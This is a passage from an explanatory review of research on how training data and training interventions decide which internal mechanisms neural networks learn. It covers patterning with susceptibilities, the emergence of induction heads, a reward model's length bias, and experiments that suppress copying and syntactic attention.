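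The log-odds formula also predicts how much the odds should change with more data. If A and B have equal loss and A's LLC is lower by 0.5, ten times as much data should multiply the odds of A by √10, or about 3.2. An even split between seeds would then become roughly 76 to 24. If the split stayed even as the data grew, either the LLCs would be equal or the formula wouldn't describe training. But *n* has no agreed meaning for gradient descent, which can pass over the same examples many times, so researchers would have to vary the number of distinct examples and the number of steps separately.

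A third kind of evidence would come from giving networks the same brief intervention at different times. One group would get a few thousand special examples at the start of training, another halfway through and a third near the end. All three would then train for equally long on identical ordinary data. If only the early group still showed an effect at the end, the timing would have mattered in a way that no posterior over the data can explain. If the effect faded equally in all three, that would support the posterior account, though the results with blurred photographs suggest that it might not.

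The result may well differ between pairs of mechanisms. Murfet told Filan that when two solutions are far apart in weight space, the choice between them depends on the whole trajectory of training, and the posterior may be a poor guide. He expects predictions from the LLC to be more reasonable when training could take either of two similar next steps from the same point, and in one toy model gradient descent did what the posterior favoured. The two-sided test could check this by comparing pairs of rules separated by low barriers with pairs separated by high ones. If Murfet is right, the effect of earlier training should fade for the low-barrier pairs and persist for the high-barrier pairs.

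## Can reweighting the data promote or suppress a chosen mechanism?

Li and colleagues kept the mix of strings fixed in their bracket experiments, but Wang and Murfet varied it using a method they call patterning. Patterning starts from the internal structure a developer wants and works back to the training data that should produce it, whereas interpretability researchers usually start from a trained network and try to work out its structure. The method requires a numerical measure of the desired structure and an estimate of how that measure shifts when each kind of example becomes slightly more common.

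### From a measurement to a change in the data

Wang and Murfet hold all weights outside an attention head at their trained values, vary the head's own weights, and record the rise in loss, φ. They average φ over many weight settings near the trained ones, with lower-loss settings counting for more, as in a Bayesian posterior. Like the LLC, this average is lower when the weights can vary more without raising the loss much.

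The susceptibility, χ, is the rate at which this average changes as the data shift towards a chosen example. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced it as a way to infer a small language model's internal structure from its responses to shifts in the data. The obvious way to measure χ would be to retrain the network with a little more of each example, but that would take far too many training runs. There is a cheaper way:

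1. Start from the trained weights and take many small, noisy training steps, with a pull that keeps the weights close to where they began. Save the weight settings along the way.
2. For each saved setting, compute φ and the loss ℓ on the example.
3. Compute how φ varies together with ℓ, after subtracting the average loss *L* from ℓ.

Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility is then χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*). Giving an example more weight makes settings with a high loss on that example less probable. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls and χ is negative. If φ is unrelated to the loss on that example, its average stays the same and χ is zero.

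As *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) explains, the susceptibility to any shift in the data is a weighted average of the susceptibilities to the single tokens involved. One set of measurements therefore covers every small reweighting. Wang and Murfet arrange the measurements in a matrix, with a row for each measure of structure and a column for each example. If d*h* lists the changes in the data and d*μ* lists the resulting changes in structure, then for small changes

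d*μ* = χ d*h*.

Patterning inverts this relation. The developer picks a target d*μ* and computes d*h* = χ† d*μ*, where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. The resulting d*h* is the smallest data change, measured by the sum of squares, that reaches the target, or that comes as close as possible if no change reaches it.

### Targets that no reweighting can reach

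Suppose a developer measures two attention heads, P and Q, and can change the amounts of two kinds of text, code and recipes. The susceptibilities are

χ = [[2, 1], [4, 2]].

One extra unit of code raises P's measure by 2 and Q's by 4. One extra unit of recipes raises them by 1 and 2. The pseudo-inverse gives these answers to three requests:

| Requested change (P, Q) | Data change (code, recipes) | Resulting change (P, Q) |
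|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (1, 2) |
| (2, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.08, 0.04) | (0.2, 0.4) |

Half a unit of code alone or one unit of recipes alone would produce the change (1, 2), as would many combinations of the two. Of all these options, 0.4 units of code with 0.2 units of recipes has the smallest sum of squares.

No mixture of the two kinds of text can produce the change (2, −1), which raises P and lowers Q, because both kinds move Q in the same direction as P and twice as far. The formula's best solution is therefore to leave the data unchanged.

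A developer who asks for (1, 0) wants to raise P by 1 and leave Q unchanged. The closest reachable result raises P by 0.2 and Q by 0.4. Scaling up the data change until P rises by 1 would raise Q by 2. A better algorithm couldn't remove this side effect, because it comes from the way the available text affects both heads. Adding a third kind of text that affected only P would remove it.

Real matrices are rarely this clear-cut. If Q's response to recipes were 2.1 instead of 2, the change (1, 0) would in theory be reachable by adding 10.5 units of code and removing 20 units of recipes. But the formula holds only for small changes, and an error of 0.1 in one measurement would determine whether the target seemed reachable. In *Patterning in Practice*, a later application of the method, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note that a good estimate of χ doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its pseudo-inverse.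 They didn't test whether a standard correction for this would change their results.

### Strengthening and suppressing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on a language model with 3 million parameters. It had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They measured the susceptibility of all 16 heads to each token in a large sample of the training text, then split the resulting matrix into pairs. Each pair links a pattern in the data to a pattern across the heads that responds to it. (The matrix for P and Q has only one such pair, which links two parts code and one part recipes to a change in Q twice as large as the change in P.)

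In the language model, the first pair accounted for about 96% of the variation and the second for about 2%. The second pair linked the induction heads, and the earlier heads they depend on, to places in the text where a pair of tokens recurs. To target one of these patterns across the heads, the formula reweights the tokens along the matching data pattern.

The researchers multiplied the loss on tokens that strongly matched the induction pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens that matched it weakly got a weight between that value and 1, and the rest kept a weight of 1. They trained four models in each condition and tested them on repeated random sequences. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed at all. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger than with a weight of 1. Models trained with a weight of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those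 trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

The suppression is not very surprising, because a weight of 0 removes the loss on the tokens that an induction head helps most to predict, so forming one lowers the total loss much less. A developer who knew what induction heads do could have found many of the same tokens by searching for repeated pairs. The experiment shows that the susceptibilities picked out suitable tokens, but it didn't test hand-picked or random tokens, so it can't show how much better the susceptibilities were than those alternatives.

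The intervention also had side effects. The data pattern contrasted repeated pairs with word endings, so it wasn't purely about repetition. In the models with a weight of 0, the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets changed too. Wang and Murfet also compared the loss on the original text for one model per condition. The unmodified model had the lowest loss and the one with a weight of 0 had the highest. The models with increased weights had stronger induction heads but predicted ordinary text slightly worse than the unmodified model.

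### Choosing between two bracket rules

Changing the loss on tokens that favour a mechanism is the less contested way to control which mechanism a network learns. The bracket task is a harder test because the Nested and Equal-Count rules both give the right answer on every training string. Wang and Murfet tried to change which rule the networks learned by adding strings on which the two rules also agree.

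They used the LLC as their measure of structure. Since a lower LLC favours a solution when losses are equal, the target for promoting Nested is to lower the LLC of the Nested solution and raise that of the Equal-Count solution. The matrix χ has two rows, χᴺ for Nested and χᴱ for Equal-Count, with a column for each training string. If the two rows are equally long as vectors, the formula reduces to

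d*h* ∝ χᴱ − χᴺ.

The developer should add strings that raise Equal-Count's LLC more than Nested's. To promote Equal-Count, the developer should do the opposite.

To find such strings, the researchers measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They averaged the values for the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy, which stood for Nested, and for the three with the lowest, which stood for Equal-Count. The largest differences between the averages came from two recognisable types of string:

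- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. They were expected to raise Nested's LLC and so promote Equal-Count.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets are in the lead for at least as much of the string as opening ones, as in `))((((`. They were expected to raise Equal-Count's LLC and so promote Nested.

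Both types are false under both rules. The researchers generated many more of each and used them to replace some of the ordinary false strings in the training data. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, combining ten seeds with ten data orders. As before, higher OOD accuracy means behaviour closer to Nested.

| Training data | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean OOD accuracy |
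|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | higher for Nested | higher for Nested, little change for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | higher for Equal-Count | lower for both, most of all for Nested | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings worked as predicted. The original data produced mostly Equal-Count networks and some Nested ones, but after the change all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Their mean score was 0.004, so none can have scored above 0.4. The data determined the rule almost completely in this direction, although Equal-Count was already the more common outcome.

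The "almost equal" strings moved the average towards Nested. The researchers had designed them to do this by making Equal-Count more complex, but the strings made both solutions simpler. Nested's LLC fell further, so the difference between the two still changed in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suspect that the changes to the data were too large for the linear formula. In the "almost equal" dataset, the researchers removed 67,100 of the 100,000 original false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones.

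A mean of 0.497 is also harder to interpret than 0.004, because it could come from an even split between the two rules or from 100 networks that each follow neither consistently. Wang and Murfet report that more networks learned Nested. But a network that tends to call unfamiliar strings false also scores high, and the many new false strings with nearly equal numbers of brackets may have encouraged that tendency. A test on new, properly nested strings of a similar shape would help rule this out.

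Even so, this is good evidence that developers can influence which rule a network learns without including any examples on which the rules disagree. Both datasets changed a large share of the false strings, but one raised OOD accuracy and the other lowered it, so the size of the change alone can't explain the results.

### How much repetition an induction head needs

If data statistics control induction heads, researchers should be able to predict their emergence from the text without measuring susceptibilities. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) identified two statistics that matter. Frequency is how often a token repeats within a passage. Reliability is how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In a passage about Marie Curie, "Marie" may recur often, and "Curie" may follow it nearly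 every time.

They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, set the frequency and reliability to chosen values, and trained one small transformer on each of 60 combinations. Induction heads formed on one side of a fairly clear boundary, which they fitted as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

The boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.89 when the frequency is 0.01, and at about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1. The total number of repeated pairs is therefore not the main factor. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads.

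Repetition alone wasn't enough either. In fully artificial data where each token was independent of the one before it, no clear induction heads formed even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. In natural text, raising the share of passages that contained a repeated pair made the heads grow faster and become stronger, but they didn't start to form significantly earlier. When only 30% of passages contained one, no induction heads formed.

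The timing depended mainly on the training settings. With *B* passages per batch and *C* tokens per passage, the number of updates before induction heads appear is approximately

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62).

For batches of 16 passages with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. This supports the view that networks converge on induction heads across a wide range of sizes. But networks with the same architecture can fail to develop them if the text falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

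How much the distance between repetitions varies may also matter. If the earlier occurrence of a token were always exactly ten places back, a head that copied from that fixed position would do as well as an induction head. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses such a choice mathematically and concludes that the diversity of these distances influences which mechanism a transformer learns. This fits the grammar experiments, where networks needed diverse sentences to learn a general rule. The analysis covers a simplified version of training, in which the first few gradient steps stand in for the whole run.

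### Removing or repeating the most influential text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to particular pieces of training text in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a trained model would change if one training sample counted for more. The usual version estimates the change in a model's loss on some test example. Chen and colleagues replaced that loss with a score for a single head and considered only the head's own weights *θ*. The influence of a sample *z* is

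*I*(*z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*f*,

where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the sample, ∇*f* is the gradient of the head's score, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss. A sample has a large positive influence if training on it moves *θ* in a direction that raises the score, after a correction for curvature.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive. Many came from LaTeX and XML, the markup languages used for scientific papers and structured data, and one was a meaningless four-letter string repeated over and over. The researchers then retrained the models through the period in which induction heads form. Deleting the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation or weakened them, and duplicating those samples made the heads form faster. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. This control, which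 the patterning experiment on induction heads lacked, shows that the choice of text matters as well as the amount.

But the heads in all these models eventually reached similar scores. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers removed a random 95% of the samples in part of this period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads depend on the training text as a whole, and that the most influential samples mainly affect how fast the heads form.

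This result may differ from Wang and Murfet's, where a weight of 0 almost prevented induction heads, because the two interventions leave different amounts of useful repetition. Chen and colleagues removed at most a tenth of the samples, for a limited period, and the remaining text still contained plenty of repeated pairs. Wang and Murfet removed the loss on the strongest induction tokens throughout training. Induction heads don't form below the boundary found by Aoyama and colleagues, while above it the amount of repetition mostly affects how quickly they grow and how strong they become. No one has measured where the modified Pythia text or the reweighted tokens fall relative to that boundary, so this explanation is still a guess.

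Chen and colleagues also used a language model to write programs that generate text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding this text increased the induction score at the end of the training period from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Patterns taken from the smallest model raised the largest model's score more than patterns taken from the largest model itself, which raised it only to 0.521. General language modelling and recall of facts hardly changed. A developer might therefore find useful data with a small model and use it to train a larger one, although the largest model retrained here had only 160 million parameters.

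### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a much larger network, a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers train language models to produce answers that score well. It learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one to the other. Since the preferred answer is often the longer one, reward models tend to favour length and elaborate formatting even when the answer is worse.

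The researchers used a benchmark that separates this bias from quality. The better answer has the more elaborate style on Easy questions, the worse answer does on Hard questions, and the styles match on Normal questions. A model that judged only content would do about equally well on all three groups. The researchers used the model's loss on each group as the measures of structure, and aimed to raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on Hard ones. They used the formula to assign a weight to each of 74,508 training pairs, then trained new models on the reweighted pairs with five seeds.

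Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard questions, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy questions and from 70.6% to 69.1% on Normal questions. Some loss on Easy questions was intended, because the original model had answered many of them correctly for the wrong reason. Reweighting the pairs by length alone did much worse, so the susceptibilities added information beyond length.

The results varied greatly by subject. Accuracy on Hard questions rose by 36 percentage points for general chat but by only 0.3 points for code. The worst side effect was on safety questions that a model ought to answer, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% while Hard accuracy rose to 89.1%. The model now did much better when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, so its bias had reversed on these questions.

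The researchers traced most of this damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. For these pairs, preferring the longer answer is usually correct. They then replaced the three measures with fifteen, one for each combination of subject and difficulty. Overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points, whereas it had fallen by 0.4 with the three measures. But the gain on Hard questions shrank from 14.2 to 10.2 points, and the loss on a separate benchmark grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. Adding rows to χ lets a developer limit more side effects, but only those someone has thought to measure.

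The same weights also reduced the bias in models from the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a model from another family. This is encouraging for patterning at scale. But the experiment measured losses on benchmark questions, so it shows that data weights can shift a large model's preferences without showing which internal computation changed.

### The gap between the formula and a training run

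In all these experiments, the formula gave the direction in which to change the data, but the researchers had to choose the size of the change by other means. Weights of 0 and 4 are far from the small changes that the linear relation describes. For the reward model, Wang and colleagues tried several targets and strengths and picked a combination that worked well. At that strength, 5.3% of the training pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. Patterning therefore still involves trial and error, and each trial requires a training run.

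*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises the more basic objection that susceptibilities are averages over weight settings near the current ones, and continued training may not behave as those averages predict. Because susceptibilities come from sampling, they also don't show whether separate continuations of training would respond the same way. Retraining answers part of this objection, since the 100 bracket networks per dataset show what training actually produced. The failed LLC prediction is a reason to take the rest of the objection seriously.

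The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computation needed to train a model well grows roughly with the square of its size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed set of its components grows only in proportion to its size. The reward model experiment shows that the method is usable at 9 billion parameters, but it used only three or fifteen measures and a training set that was small compared with the text used for pretraining.

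The developer also has to know which mechanism to target. In the induction experiment, the researchers already knew what induction heads look like and which text they respond to. In the bracket experiment, they needed trained networks that followed each rule before they could compute the weights. For the reward model, they needed a benchmark that exposed the bias. If no one has yet identified a mechanism in any network, a developer who wants to prevent it has no way to measure its row of χ.

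## If training is changed to suppress one mechanism, what survives and what else changes?

Wang and Murfet almost prevented induction heads from forming by giving zero weight to the tokens that these heads predict best. They tracked the heads and the loss, but not whether the models lacked other abilities. A developer who wants to suppress a mechanism needs to know which abilities depend on it. Induction heads are a good test case because of a well-known claim that much of language models' flexibility comes from these heads.

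### The claim about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of text in its prompt to do better on what follows, without changing its weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most of it in large transformers. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window.

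An induction head copies exactly, so the claim also requires a looser version. That version would find something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token, then promote something similar to what came next. Olsson and colleagues found heads that copied exact sequences and also seemed to complete more abstract patterns.

They supported the causal part of the claim in two ways. They changed the architecture so that each attention head could blend a position's key, the vector that determines which tokens attend to it, with the key of the position before:

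*k*ⱼ ← *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This lets a single layer do what an induction head normally needs two layers for. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed induction heads from small trained models, which greatly reduced in-context learning.

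"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no experiments that remove induction heads from its largest models, and it describes the evidence linking these heads to in-context learning in those models as correlational. It also notes that another explanation is possible. During the period when induction heads form, models may be learning to combine the outputs of different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning.

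### Why removing a part from a finished network isn't enough

If an ability disappears when researchers remove a head from a trained network, that network depends on that head for the ability. As Barez and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The rest of the network learned alongside the head and may have come to rely on its output. If the head had never formed, training might have produced the ability some other way.

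Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She says shutting off a neuron can ruin performance at some task because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model, even if its own function is something else. She also gives the example of image classifiers, where some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improves when researchers prevent these neurons from developing, even though they look essential. Biderman and colleagues describe them as a vestige of early training.

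A component's role can also change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows fixed sets of attention heads through training and reports that, in one model, a set that at first harmed the model's answers later helped them. Removing those heads at the end of training would give the wrong idea of what they did earlier.

Making a mechanism easier to learn can show that it is sufficient for an ability, but not that the ability depends on it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a small transformer learned an artificial in-context task, and its training could be described by 19 quantities. Three of these together make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head emerged as before or slightly faster, and the loss fell in much the same way. This supports Olsson and colleagues by showing that induction heads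 are sufficient for a simple task. To find out whether in-context learning needs them, researchers have to keep them from forming and see whether the ability still develops.

### Training without credit for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed training to suppress induction heads. They left out the loss on each token that an induction head could have predicted, but the model still read every token of the unchanged text. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

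A token at position *j* counts as predictable if the pair formed by it and the token before it has already appeared in the passage:

(*x*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) = (*x*ⱼ₋₁, *x*ⱼ) for some earlier position *i*.

The training loss is the average over all the other positions. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat slept", the pair "The cat" occurs twice, so the second "cat" doesn't count towards the loss. The word "slept" does count, because "cat slept" is new.

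HAPAX penalises exact copying as well as removing its benefit. In this example, a model that copied what followed "cat" last time would predict "sat" and incur a high loss on "slept". Exact copying fails in the same way at every position that counts towards the loss, because the correct token is never one that followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token. This penalty helps to explain some of the results.

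The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens each, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. They measured copying by repeating random sequences of 25 tokens and checking whether each model predicted the last token of the repetition. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's.

A model that learns from 31.7% fewer tokens might copy less simply because it has had less training. To rule this out, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of masked positions in each passage, but chose the positions at random. After 5,000 steps, the three models compared as follows:

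| Training | Copying accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions masked | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The result therefore depended on which positions were masked, not how many. But the control doesn't separate the effect of removing the benefit of copying from the effect of penalizing copying, because random masking does neither.

The HAPAX model copied more accurately later in training. If the normal model still scored about 94% at the end, the HAPAX model must have been right about 30% of the time, more than twice as often as at step 5,000.

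The heads changed too. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads attended very strongly to the token that an induction head should copy, and they developed this pattern suddenly. Only one head in the HAPAX model ever reached the same level, and it did so gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads that came closest to the induction pattern, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. (Normally trained models also contain heads that suppress copying, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes.)

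### Which abilities survived

To test in-context learning beyond copying, Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the input. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo". Each prompt contained five worked examples.

The right answer can still appear in the prompt by accident. If a task has only a few possible answers, one of the five examples may well share its answer with the question, and a model can score by repeating it. The researchers therefore ran a second version that kept the right answer out of the examples. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

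| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

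Overall, the HAPAX model did about as well as the normal one on the standard version and better when the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples. The second result doesn't necessarily mean that it understood the tasks better, because training had penalised it for repeating what came before, and in this version repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong. For example, if the task is to label reviews "positive" or "negative" and the right label is "positive", all five examples are labelled "negative". A model that avoids repetition is then more likely to answer "positive", whether or not it understands the task.

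The word-form and translation tasks give a fairer comparison because their answers rarely recur, so keeping the answer out of the prompt made almost no difference. The HAPAX model still scored higher on them, perhaps partly by not repeating wrong answers from the prompt. But a model whose in-context learning depended on induction heads should have done much worse.

The timing also counts against such a dependence. On tests that kept the answer out, neither the normal nor the HAPAX models in two further pairs of runs scored above 3% until step 3,000, and then both improved together. The normal models had gained most of their ability to use earlier text by step 1,600. The HAPAX models skipped this copying stage but still improved on the harder tasks when the normal models did. Someone who saw only the normal runs might have concluded that copying led to the harder tasks, because it came first.

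A different mechanism may be responsible for these tasks in both kinds of model. *Function-vector heads* are attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), by Yin and Steinhardt, treats them as distinct from induction heads, though the two are correlated. They found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for performance on such tasks, and their evidence suggested that some function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX, and removing them reduced accuracy. They evidently don't have to begin as induction heads, even if some do in normal training.

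The HAPAX models' loss didn't improve between the 50th and the 500th token, and later in training it was higher at the 500th. In-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measured it therefore disappeared along with copying, so these results don't refute their 2022 claim. Şahin and colleagues then restricted the measure to passages where copying couldn't predict either token. The normal model no longer showed a sudden jump, and the two models did about equally well. The original measure had mostly recorded copying, so it was a poor guide to the other abilities called in-context learning.

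### The cost, and how far to trust the result

The HAPAX model did much worse than the normal model on tasks where the answer was in the input. When asked for the first of three listed words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model. When asked to pick out a person's name from a sentence, it was right 19.9% of the time, compared with 72.0%. It also became less able to repeat passages of natural text during training.

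The HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the normal model, which shows how common repetition is. On a typical token, the HAPAX model gave the right answer about a third of the probability that the normal model did (e^(−1.09) ≈ 0.34). Yet its loss was lower than the normal model's at the tested positions where copying couldn't help. Its writing was also judged fluent more often by a language model, which rated 84% of the normal model's samples not fluent, often because they fell into loops. The intervention was aimed at one mechanism, and it made the model worse at extracting information but better at continuing a story.

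The main comparison rests on one seed for each condition. The published error margins reflect the number of test questions, not the variation between training runs, so a gap of about one percentage point, as between 19.5% and 20.6%, is weak evidence of a difference. Two further seeds showed the same broad pattern, although they were trained on different hardware and with a different number format. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also showed it, scoring 23.0% with normal training and 25.2% with HAPAX. Because all these scores are low, it is also unclear whether more demanding kinds of in-context learning would survive.

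A stricter version of HAPAX also masked tokens that an induction head could predict by matching similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This raised the share of masked tokens to 52.5% and cut copying accuracy by 89%. But accuracy on the 34 tasks also fell, to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. The masking may have removed too much useful training, or these tasks may depend somewhat on a looser kind of copying, as Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis suggests. The random-mask control can't distinguish between these explanations, because it matched only the milder version.

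### Suppressing attention to grammar

In HAPAX, the training loss no longer rewarded the function the researchers wanted to suppress. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, kept the original training objective but penalised one way of meeting it. They studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, which the researchers call *syntactic attention structure*.

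In normal training, this structure appeared abruptly at around step 20,000. By about step 30,000, the models had also become much better at a test of difficult grammar. The test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", than to an incorrect one, such as "These patients do respect himself", so guessing scores 0.5.

To see whether the second change depended on the first, Chen and colleagues used a parser to find the grammatically related words in each training sentence. They then added a term to the loss:

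*L* = *L*₀ + λ Σ γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where *L*₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over related pairs of words, and γ is the strongest attention that any head pays between the two. With λ at 0.001, training suppresses the structure. With λ below zero, training promotes it. The training text stayed the same, so this was not a data intervention.

They trained three seeds in each condition:

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
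|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

Suppressing the mechanism throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. By step 300,000, the models trained this way beat guessing by about half as much as normal models did, although the size of the gap is uncertain because there were three seeds and the standard errors were 0.05. Other abilities suffered less. After further training on each of a set of general language tasks, the models trained with suppression averaged 0.73 and the normal models 0.74.

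The suppressed models' loss also dropped sharply at around step 6,000, long before the normal models' did. Chen and colleagues think these models had learned to use words from further away, with less regard to grammar. This strategy seems to compete with syntactic attention, which would explain why suppressing syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps helped at first. After the researchers lifted the penalty, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower. By step 300,000 the gain was no longer significant. The briefly suppressed models' predictions still differed from those of normal models by more than normal models' predictions differ across seeds, so early training had a lasting effect that the overall scores didn't show.

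The effect depended heavily on when suppression ended. When it lasted well past step 6,000, the sharp rise in syntactic attention never came, even after the penalty was lifted. Models turned out worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during the early drop in loss. These results resemble the lasting damage that blurred photographs cause in image networks, but the researchers compared the longer suppressions at step 100,000, so a slower recovery remains possible.

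The experiment is good evidence that grammar depends on something the penalty blocks, but syntactic attention may not be the exact cause. The penalty discourages every head from attending to the words that matter most for grammar, so it could deprive any mechanism of the information it needs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related factor could be responsible. They also found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammar scores across 25 normally trained seeds, so comparing seeds alone would have missed the dependence.

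### Return, replacement and loss

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. They repeatedly randomised the weights of any head that showed a moderately strong induction pattern. The heads came back, and a model with 160 million parameters ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's record of those heads, training stalled and the induction pattern grew stronger in every head.

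They also added a penalty on the induction pattern, much as Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention. The pattern weakened, but the models could still repeat random sequences because they had learned to read the information from the position next to the usual one. A developer who checked only for the standard pattern would have thought the penalty had worked.

Together with the HAPAX and BERT results, these attempts show three possible outcomes of suppression:

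| Outcome | Example | Did the training loss still favour the function? |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism returns | induction heads after a reset; syntactic attention after 3,000 steps of suppression | yes |
| Another mechanism takes over its function | copying from a neighbouring position | yes |
| The function is lost, at least in part | copying under HAPAX | no |
| | grammar with syntactic attention suppressed throughout | yes, but the penalty blocked the usual route |

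The survival of in-context learning under HAPAX doesn't clearly fit any of these. If function-vector heads also produce in-context learning in normal models, the ability never depended on copying, so no other mechanism had to replace it. Evidence for replacement would have to show that the new mechanism performs a function that the old one performs in normal training, as with the shifted copying.

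If a suppressed mechanism returns, that supports the idea that networks converge on the same mechanisms regardless of intervention, but only for interventions that leave the training objective unchanged. If a different mechanism replaces it, that is evidence that networks converge in behaviour but not in implementation. Whether the algorithm has changed depends on how loosely one describes it. For example, a network that reads from a neighbouring position has a different attention pattern, but it still finds an earlier match and copies what followed. If the function is lost, the networks no longer behave alike, which contradicts the idea of convergence at every level.

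The results suggest that a mechanism is hard to remove while the loss still favours its function and the network has another route to it. Removing the incentive to copy suppressed the copying mechanism better than resetting heads or penalising their attention, but it also removed the useful behaviour. This pattern is plausible, but only two mechanisms have been studied well, so it may not hold for others.

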